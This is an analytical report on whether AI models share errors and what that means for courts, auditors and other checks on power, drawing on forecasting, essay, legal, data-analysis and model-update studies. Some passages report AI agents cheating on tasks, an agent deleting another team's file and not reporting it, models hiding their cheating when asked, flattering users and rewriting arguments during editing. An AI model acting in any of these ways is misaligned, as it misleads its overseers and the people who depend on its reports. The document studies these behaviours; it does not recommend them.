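In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model estimated the probability of a yes, and its error was that estimate minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of checks, three forecasters with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

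The events had already happened when the models forecast them, so the models may have known some of the outcomes. But when Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty, the correlation was 0.78.

Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. This comparison is unreliable because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the answers are yes. Their forecasts are unrelated, but both errors are negative when the answer is yes and positive when it is no. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75.

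The models did much better than random guessers, with average squared errors between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.33 for random numbers. But the same events can surprise even excellent forecasters. If they all give an outsider a 20% chance of winning an election and the outsider wins, they all have an error of −0.8, although 20% may have been a sensible forecast. So the models' 0.77 is comparable with a human figure only if both come from signed errors on similar questions. Spiro did not calculate such a figure for individual Metaculus users.

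All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. This shared overestimate is clearer evidence of a common mistake. The 0.77 correlation doesn't include it, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around each model's own average.

### Arguments and choices of what matters

Models seem to make much more similar arguments than people do when they write about contested questions. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave five models from different companies the questions from 195 New York Times debates, to which 1,039 invited contributors had written responses. They called an essay's main argument unique if no other essay in the same group made substantially the same one. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In longer debates from the Boston Review, the figures were 78.6%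 for people and 18.4% for models.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to achieve total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others discussed how advertisers had exploited social anxiety, or what religious purification rituals are for.

Part of the sameness comes from how people use the models. When the researchers asked each model for a varied set of essays, between 45% and 82% of its arguments were unique, depending on the model. A typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models together produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. The 68% is probably more relevant to checks on power, because someone who exposes an abuse may at first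 be the only one to make the argument.

The comparison may overstate how varied people's opinions usually are. Newspaper editors presumably invite contributors to a debate because they disagree, so five contributors will usually have more varied opinions than five officials in the same ministry. *Argument Collapse* also measures how varied arguments are, not how often they are wrong, and a unique argument can be a bad one.

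An AI model did most of the sorting in this study, but it compared what the essays argued, and on a sample it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time about whether two arguments substantially overlapped. Many other studies of homogenization instead convert each text into a long list of numbers and calculate how closely the lists align. Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that text length can strongly affect one version of this measure. This problem led Liu to withdraw his Reddit finding. The same 20,000 comments had an average similarity of 0.904 when cut to 10 words and 0.968 when cut to 150. That difference was eight times the change Liu had first attributed to the period after ChatGPT's release.

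Liu and Shu then replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any real convergence of opinion. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the original result. Among programs trained specifically to compare sentences, one was barely affected by length, but another was affected even more. A common correction can also reverse a real effect.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared what people and AI models pick out of the same 120 web pages. Readers had highlighted passages for their own purposes, and 18 models from 11 companies ranked the sentences on each page by importance. On a typical page of 70 sentences, where each reader or model selected 14, two readers chose 4.1 of the same sentences, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose 8.7. Much of this overlap arises because readers and models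 favor sentences of a certain length in certain parts of a page. Two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than these preferences would produce, and the two models shared 2.8 more.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are an unusually similar pair. Excess agreement for the median pair of models was 2.3 times the human level, and 28 of the 153 pairs were below the human level. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did. Newer models agreed with one another more, at 1.4 times the human level for two models from 2024 and 4.4 times for two from 2026. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but no more than readers agreed with each other.

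All the models followed the same instruction, while the readers had none and read for different reasons, so some of the gap comes from the task. The same gap could appear in real institutions. An auditor and a reporter normally read a ministry's report with different questions in mind. If both ask a model for the report's main points, they lose some of that difference.

### Similar answers that are usually right

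Models can give the same answers because they are accurate. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested this on a task close to what judges do when a contract doesn't cover a dispute. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated in a real contract and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the text. Members of the public were right about half the time, law students barely more often, and experienced lawyers 59% of the time. The models were right 88% of the time, and models with different training repeatedly gave the same answer.

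If the models always failed together, everyone who relied on them would be wrong at the same time in 12% of cases. Two lawyers with independent errors would both be wrong in 17% of cases, and three would all be wrong in 7%. So two institutions that share a model could fail together less often than two that each ask a different lawyer. Three lawyers would offer more protection than the models, but only if their errors were independent. Lawyers who went to similar schools and read the same cases probably make some of the same errors.

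The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. That was still better than any group of people did. But the pattern suggests that when the models are wrong, they tend to mistake unusual arrangements for ordinary ones. If courts and auditors all relied on such models, they might overlook the same strange clause in a government contract, and an abuse may depend on such a clause.

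### Where models differ

The best evidence that AI need not narrow the range of approaches comes from data analysis. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to two AI agents that write and run their own code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They had each agent do the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

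Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and it produced 18 estimates per attempt, compared with 16 per team. Claude Code produced 53 per attempt and tried a wider range of methods. Neither agent built a statistical model that exactly matched one from a human team.

Claude Code's results were more uniform than its methods. Of its estimates, 77% could not be distinguished from zero, compared with 59% of the human teams' estimates, and 4% were significantly positive, compared with 19%. When combining several questions into one scale of support for social policy, both agents produced results that differed from the human results in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions than people did. Even so, the agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones.

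These results show that institutions using the same model won't necessarily run the same analysis. But 20 attempts by one model are less independent than attempts by 20 separate researchers, because any fact or method the model lacks will be missing from all 20.

The agents' conclusions were easier to change than their estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of attempts, up from 10%. The estimates hardly changed, but Claude Code had left out the rule for deciding what they showed. A subtler prompt, which gave the agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration, changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Among the human teams, by contrast, researchers' prior views were associated with both the methods they chose and the conclusions they reported.

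So if one added instruction can decide the verdict, varied methods offer little protection against central steering. But nobody told the human teams to find support, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted that instruction better.

Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents take improper shortcuts on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so even models from one company vary. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another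 team was using and didn't report it.

Such different rates limit how often two models can fail together. If one institution used GPT-6.2 Astra and another used Gemini 3.8 Flash for tasks like these, the two models would cheat together at most 0.8% of the time. The correlation between their failures would be at most about 0.07, even if Astra cheated only when Gemini did. Models with similar rates may cheat on the same tasks, but average rates can't show whether they do.

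Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. An institution could reduce this problem by choosing a better model, but changing suppliers probably wouldn't eliminate it.

### Why would rival companies' models be alike?

The most obvious cause is shared data. Developers train their models on large parts of the public internet, so the models learn many of the same facts, stories and mistakes. People made some of those mistakes first. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users most overestimated the chance of a yes on largely the same topics as the models later did (correlation 0.87). On technology questions, both overestimated it by 25 percentage points. The comparison covered only five topics, so it is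 suggestive at best.

Models may even have seen people's answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that forecasts from prediction sites can end up in a model's training data or web search results. A less direct resemblance appears in numerical estimates. People's estimates of sizes or quantities drift toward the middle of the range, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar compression in models' estimates.

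If models mostly repeat common human errors, an official who consults one may make the same mistakes as before. But a model that has learned from everyone may make the most common error every time, whereas some people would have answered differently.

After this stage, developers train their models to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Similarities in this training probably also contribute to shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *Argument Collapse* found that automated evaluators designed to reflect human preferences favored common arguments over rare ones and AI-written essays over human ones. A developer who trained a model to satisfy such evaluators would push it toward the arguments that other models already make. Changing a model's internal design may not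 prevent this, since Goel and colleagues saw little sign that an alternative design called Mamba made models more diverse.

Developers also increasingly use existing models to write or label training material for new ones, because collecting judgments from people is slow and expensive. This can pass on mistakes from one company's model to another's. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them. A match that close suggests copying or a common origin more than separate training on similar text.

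The link between accuracy and shared errors may partly reflect which questions accurate models still get wrong. As models improve, they stop making stray mistakes on easy questions. Their remaining mistakes are mostly on questions with a very plausible wrong answer or a faulty answer key, so when accurate models are wrong, they will give the same answer more often, even if their developers have nothing in common.

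Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested some explanations for the similarity. Pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country, which is evidence against national style or national data being the main cause. Ten pairs of older, non-AI programs that choose important sentences showed almost no excess agreement, so using a machine to choose doesn't by itself explain the similarity.

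Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. To do so, researchers would have to make models less alike without making them less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem. If imitation is the main cause, institutions that want independent advice could look for suppliers that don't train on rivals' output. Changing suppliers will help much less if the main cause is that every developer learns from the same human record.

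### Which comparisons include people?

| Type of task | How alike the models are | Did people do the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Exam and legal questions (Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | Often the same wrong answer, though difficulty may explain much of it | No |
| Forecasts (Spiro) | Errors strongly correlated, partly because they share the outcome | Yes, but with no matching correlation for individuals |
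| Debate essays (*Argument Collapse*) | Far more alike than people | Yes, but editors had chosen the writers |
| Choosing important sentences (Nakayashiki and Watanabe) | Usually more alike than people, especially the newest models | Yes, but without the models' instruction |
| Predicting contract terms (Arbel and Hoffman) | Mostly the same answer, and usually right | Yes, for accuracy |
| Data analysis (Alizadeh and colleagues) | Methods at least as varied as people's | Yes |
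| Cheating on tasks (Gray Swan) | Very different rates | No |

On present evidence, models resemble one another more than people do in what they argue and what they notice, but not in how they analyze data. The evidence on whether models share more mistakes than people do is weaker. The studies that used exams could identify wrong answers, but they didn't test people on the same exams. Essays, highlighted passages and data analyses allow a comparison with people, but these tasks have no answer key, so greater similarity doesn't necessarily mean more shared mistakes.

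Arbel and Hoffman's experiment could be used to compare models' errors with people's, because lawyers attempted the same task as the models and the original contracts show which answers were right. If pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong term more often than pairs of lawyers who were both wrong, that would be direct evidence that models share more errors than people do on at least one task that courts perform.

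## Does AI advice make officials' judgments more alike?

Even if a court and an audit office buy AI models that make the same mistakes, they can still reach different conclusions. Similar models make two officials' judgments more alike only if both officials consult a model about the same matter, ask it something that bears on their decisions, and change those decisions because of the answer. Suppose a judge and an auditor review the same abuses of power, and each consults a model on half of them and follows its advice in half of those cases. If their choices are independent, both will follow the model on only about 6% of the abuses (0.25 × 0.25).

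The overlap will be larger if both use AI for the same kinds of cases. Everyone is tempted to ask for help with long, technical files, and officials often have the weakest views of their own on those files.

### How much weight does it take?

Suppose two officials each judge how serious an abuse is, and each blends a private view with advice from the same model:

judgment = (1 − w) × private view + w × advice

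Here w is the weight on the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). Suppose also that the officials' private errors are independent, and that the model's errors are about as large as theirs and unrelated to them. The correlation between the errors in the two final judgments is then

w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

The numerator is the variation both officials take from the model, and the denominator is the total variation in one official's judgment. If the officials' private errors already have a correlation of r, the numerator becomes w² + r(1 − w)².

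| Weight on advice | Correlation if private errors are independent | Correlation if private errors already correlate at 0.5 | Chance that both badly underestimate the abuse (independent private errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.9% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.3% |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 5.7% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 15.9% |

The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve. An underestimate counts as bad if an official working alone would make one at least that large 16% of the time.

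Light use of AI barely correlates the two officials' judgments, because the formula squares the weight given to the advice. The correlation rises from 0.16 when the advice supplies 30% of each judgment to 0.84 when it supplies 70%. When the advice supplies half of each judgment, the correlation is 0.5 if the officials use the same model, and 0.4 if they use different companies' models whose errors correlate at 0.8.

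As officials give the advice more weight, the chance that both fail badly falls at first, because a second opinion makes each of them more accurate. It rises above its starting level only when the advice makes up a little more than half of each judgment. Real models learned from human writing and probably share some of the officials' errors, so the early benefit would be smaller than in the table.

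Advice can also make officials agree much more without giving them many errors in common. When both officials give the advice a weight of 30%, the average gap between their judgments shrinks by 30%, but their errors correlate at only 0.16. Less disagreement among officials is therefore not enough to show that they make the same mistakes.

### What do judges ask AI?

The largest experiment in a working court system took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. They gave 1,197 judges an assistant called JudgeGPT, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and six lectures on how to use it. Another 180 judges got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

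Training affected use far more than access did. In the first 40 weeks, judges who attended the lectures on JudgeGPT sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who took the general course. The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, so even the trained judges sent only roughly one prompt for every five cases.

In nearly 60% of the prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing. In another fifth, the judge delegated the substance, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order while giving little input. At those rates, a typical trained judge would have delegated substance about 40 times while deciding about 1,000 cases. Some judges presumably delegated it far more often.

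JudgeGPT's records also don't include what judges asked other AI systems. In a follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The experiment therefore compares judges with more AI help to judges with less, and it can't show how either group would have judged without AI.

Even requests for information can make judges' decisions more alike. For each question, JudgeGPT searches 129,235 documents and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model. Two judges who ask the same question will probably get much the same passages, and both may miss a useful precedent that ranked eleventh. But Pakistani judges shared a source before JudgeGPT existed. About 85% of its documents came from easylaw.ai, a database they commonly use when drafting judgments, so JudgeGPT changed their search method more than their sources.

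Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases, about 6% more at the median level of exposure, and litigants did not appeal more often. The lack of additional appeals is weak evidence against shared errors, because litigants may not notice a mistake and the judge who hears the appeal may consult the same assistant.

Mehmood and colleagues also ran judges' written opinions through an AI-text detector. It classified about 15% of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated. The estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher for trained judges who used JudgeGPT, though the statistical evidence for this increase is not strong. An AI grader somewhat preferred the opinions that trained judges wrote after the course to their earlier ones. On a sample, two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the grader about as often as they agreed with each other. However, Goel and colleagues found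 that models give higher ratings to answers from similar models, so an AI grader could favor AI-assisted writing.

The main results don't show whether judges who used the assistant began to decide cases more alike, because they compare group averages, and an average can stay the same while judges' decisions move closer to it. Researchers could test this by giving judges from each group the same invented cases, as interviewers did with US federal judges in 1979, and comparing how much decisions vary within each group.

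### How often do judges follow a recommendation?

Courts used statistical advice long before they had chatbots. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or demand cash bail. In randomly chosen hearings, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates risk mainly from a person's age and criminal history. The experiment compared these hearings with those in which the judge saw no recommendation.

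The judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendations in slightly under 70% of cases, but the judge usually reached the same decision without seeing the recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. If advice swayed each of two officials in 5.6% of cases, independently of each other, it would sway both on the same case about 0.3% of the time. That figure would rise to 5.6% if advice always swayed them on the same cases.

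The Dane County result is typical. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed mostly American research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts. They concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Stevenson and Doleac found that a tool's influence on judges fell over time, whereas we'd expect it to rise if judges were becoming dependent on the tool.

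Judges already take shared advice from people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but in practice they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If such judges gave a risk score some of the weight they give that recommendation, their decisions might be no more alike than before.

Judges who reject a tool's advice don't always improve on it. Angelova and colleagues found that some of the 62 judges they studied did better than the algorithm. Those judges seem to have used details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the alleged crime, and used them well. Less successful judges were too ready to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

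These findings may not carry over to chatbots. Most of the tools produce simple statistical scores, which a judge can easily ignore. A chatbot can also supply arguments, sources and a finished draft, and a judge who starts from a draft has to notice what is wrong with it and rewrite it. The research on risk scores is good evidence that judges don't automatically follow a machine's advice, but weaker evidence about what happens when the machine writes the first draft.

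### Do officials who use AI differ less from one another?

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Colorado with eight officials who decide claims for unemployment benefits. The officials wrote follow-up questions for the workers and former employers in 200 past claims. Each claim went to four officials, two working alone and two using an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted questions. Experienced reviewers then compared the questions without knowing who had used the tool.

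The tool made no detectable difference to average quality, and it saved an insignificant four seconds per claim. But two officials said it often helped them find topics they might have missed. When nobody used the tool, reviewers strongly preferred the other officials' questions to theirs. That preference disappeared when the two had the tool. Two people are too few to establish a general effect, especially since the researchers singled them out based on what they said after using it.

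Weaker officials caught up with stronger ones, so this kind of convergence looks welcome. However, two equally good questionnaires can ask about different things, and the trial did not measure the benefit decisions that followed. Magesh and colleagues trained the tool on claims handled by officials whom managers considered among the most experienced. If those officials tended to neglect some line of inquiry, the tool could pass the omission on to everyone who uses it.

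The Colorado trial also shows how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Reviewers compared questions officials wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the new questions 56% of the time and the originals 26%. If researchers had compared only AI-assisted questions with the originals, they would have credited the tool with an improvement that officials also made without it.

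The documents officials sign may converge more than the officials' own judgments. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an AI model. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among people who had the model write much of the text than among people without AI. This is a relative increase; a rise from 30% to about 51% would be an increase of that size.

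People chose how much to use the model, so those with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write their essays. The 28 people who used it lightly or not at all wrote essays much like those of the group without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was.

Models can also change an argument when people ask only for editing. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. The students' own revisions were small and changed the essays in many different directions, while the models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes altered the argument. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks,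 and a Claude model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

This is a risk for courts. The lectures in Pakistan recommended improving text as a low-risk use of AI, and the judges who attended used AI this way more. A judge who has already decided a case and only wants clearer prose may sign an opinion whose reasoning has changed, and later courts will read that reasoning instead of what the judge intended.

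Scientific peer review resembles officials' work more than student essays do, because experts apply common standards to decide what passes. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, each with one review that a detector classified as human and one it classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human reviews gave 4.13. The AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results, while the human reviews commented more on clarity and relevance. The conference had forbidden AI-generated reviews, so a ban alone may not keep AI out of expert judgment.

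Checks can fail together even when their verdicts vary, if their criteria change in the same way. Auditors who use AI may miss the same fraud if they all test whether a ministry's figures add up and pay less attention to whether its explanations make sense. But the study compared one human review with one AI review of each paper, so it can't show whether two AI reviews agree with each other more than two human reviews do.

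### Agreeing on the truth or on a mistake

Suppose five of ten auditors judge a contract corrupt and five judge it clean. If AI advice leads all ten to call it clean, the public is worse off if the contract was corrupt and better off if it was not. Disagreement falls by the same amount either way, so researchers can tell which happened only when the right answer is known. The essays on money and happiness have no right answer, and the studies of peer reviews and benefit claims have no independent record of which judgments were correct.

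In Dane County, researchers could check whether people missed court or faced new charges, but they couldn't know how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Because assignment was random, the same share of people in the groups with and without recommendations would, on average, have offended after a signature release. If fewer people are released and go on to offend when the judge sees recommendations, the judge must have demanded bail from more of the people who would have offended. Researchers can detect any change in unnecessary bail the same way.

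The recommendations moved the judge's decisions slightly closer to the formula's, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge.

Spiro tested whether AI had influenced the crowd of forecasters on Metaculus. He compared the crowd's forecasts from before November 2022 with those from February 2023 onward, on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts had moved toward what AI models would predict. But they had also moved toward what eventually happened, so the crowd could have moved closer to the models just by learning from the news. After Spiro adjusted for the known outcomes, a model forecast 10 percentage points above the crowd's earlier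 forecast was associated with a rise of only about 0.2 points in the crowd's forecast, which he could not distinguish from zero.

The test could easily have missed a real influence. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The test measured influence about two months after ChatGPT's release, but used predictions from later models that forecasters could not have consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters also had good reason to ignore AI, because their average squared error was about half that of the best model. Officials with less skill at a task might defer to AI more.

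Spiro also found no fall in the variance of the crowd's forecasts. That variance measures how much the crowd's forecast differed from question to question, so individual forecasters could have grown more alike without changing it.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) could see directly when advice led people away from a right answer. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and asked each to predict one of three things from short profiles: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. Participants answered, read predictions and reasons from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. The advisers were simple prediction programs whose reasons a language model had put into words. Each was right 70% of the time, compared with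 64% for people's first answers.

Three advisers made people more accurate than one did on the income and dating tasks, but five were no better than three. Agreement among the advisers had a strong effect. The table covers people whose first answer was right when most of the three advisers were wrong.

| Task | Kept the right answer when all three advisers were wrong | Kept the right answer when one adviser dissented |
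|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so the dissenting adviser always agreed with the person who was right. An official who suspects an abuse might likewise need only one source of support to resist a mistaken majority.

Dissent also made people more likely to reject good advice. When a person's first answer on the income task was wrong, they switched 90% of the time if all the advisers were right, but 46% of the time if one adviser dissented from a correct majority. Dissent made people harder to persuade, but did not clearly make them better at telling good advice from bad.

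These participants were online workers answering 50 quick questions, and a judge or auditor would usually have more time, more knowledge and more to lose. Human groups can also pull people away from the truth. Tsuchiya and Baba cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong group 37% of the time on an easy visual question. Tsuchiya and Baba's questions were much harder, so deferring was more reasonable, and the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

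A unanimous answer deserves more trust when the advisers are independent. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time. If all five run on the same model, it is right only 70% of the time, though the official sees five matching answers in both cases.

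## What changes when one supplier's update reaches many institutions at once?

Institutions that rely on the same AI model share its current mistakes and any change its developer makes later. The strongest argument that AI differs in kind from party loyalty, shared sources and fear is based on these later changes. A developer can change a model's behavior in one place, sometimes within hours, and every institution that uses the model may get the change without deciding to accept it. By contrast, a party leader who wants a thousand judges to rule differently has to persuade, frighten or replace them.

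A shared update can be dangerous even if it barely affects the average correlation between checks' failures. Suppose four checks rely on one model. For 51 weeks of the year they fail independently, each 20% of the time. In the remaining week, a bad update makes each fail 90% of the time. Over the whole year, the correlation between any two checks' failures is less than 0.06, so they look almost independent. But in the bad week all four fail together on 66% of abuses, compared with 0.16% in any other week. An accidental fault will rarely coincide with a serious abuse, but someone who plans a bad update can time it to coincide with one.

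### Who can change a model?

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers to make some answers more likely than others. Many also write rules for how the model should behave and use them to guide training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that an application gives the model before the user's message, and the user usually can't see it. An institution can often add its own instructions, filter the answers or choose which documents the model searches.

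| Layer | Who controls it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | When the developer releases the retrained model |
| Written rules | The developer | Once training or prompts reflect them |
| System prompt | The developer, or the company that built the application | Almost at once |
| Local settings | The institution or its contractor | Almost at once, but only in that institution |

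According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries and trains its models to respect them, application developers give directions within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A court's own instructions can therefore narrow what a model does but can't override OpenAI's firmest rules.

Companies between the supplier and the institution can change a model too. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, notes in a memo to US agencies that they often get models through resellers or as part of other software (Vought 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Those companies may add their own prompts, filters or training, so officials may not know who wrote the instructions their tool follows.

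### The same disputes, a newer model

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a small test of what an ordinary update can do. Two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, each decided the same 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over matters such as unauthorized withdrawals and card charges. The disputes came from Kleros, an online platform that sends such cases to randomly selected human jurors.

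The two versions reached the same decision in 88 of 99 cases. Ten of the 11 changed decisions favored the exchange, whose win rate rose from 86% to 95%, while customers' wins fell from 14 to five. If each change had been equally likely to favor either side, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time.

The newer version, Opus 4.8, was stricter about proof. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022, and Lemon offered no evidence that the customer had authorized it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer, citing a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defense was weak but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

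A lawyer could defend either answer, so someone who read only one ruling might see nothing wrong. If the same shift applied to 10,000 disputes a year, about 900 more customers would lose, although no legislature or court had changed the law. The human jurors' results were closer to Opus 4.7's 14 customer wins than to the three from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5, so the update seems to have moved Claude's rulings away from the jurors' and toward ChatGPT's.

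Kleros's chief executive, its research director and a member of its supervisory board wrote the article. They have a commercial interest in this result, since they recommend panels of several AI models, much like the human panels Kleros already runs. They published their data, but it covers only 99 disputes from one company and two versions of one model. They don't report running the same version twice, so some of the 11 changes may be random, though chance alone doesn't easily explain their direction.

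### Two changes that went wrong

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes in one update, and that each had looked useful. One rewarded the model for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it released the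 update without announcing it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode also showed that written rules don't guarantee a model's behavior. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's rules already prohibited its models from flattering users.

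An update that reaches many institutions doesn't necessarily push them all in the same direction. If it made a model flatter its users, a suspicious auditor might read that a contract looks corrupt, while a trusting judge might read that the same contract looks fine. Both would lose a source of objections when they needed one.

The change to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did push its answers in one direction. On May 14, 2025, Grok spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions (heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*). xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, which it said "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted in IT-Online). Neowin (2025) reported that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI did not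 name the person.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor its answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February (The Decoder 2025), when Grok briefly censored some sources (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

If xAI's own explanations are accurate, one person could, without the company's approval, change what a widely used chatbot told the public about politics. Users noticed quickly because Grok raised the subject when nobody had asked. A prompt that affected only answers about one minister's contracts would have been much harder to notice.

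### A deliberate change to the rules

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values that now underlie the rules: models should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care.

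The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found that the absolute limits and the ranking of instructions were largely the same (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). But OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from a level that users can't override to one they can. It also added a section on how models should support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Such support would help a developer repair a model, but it could also help a dishonest developer misuse one unless other rules prevented it.

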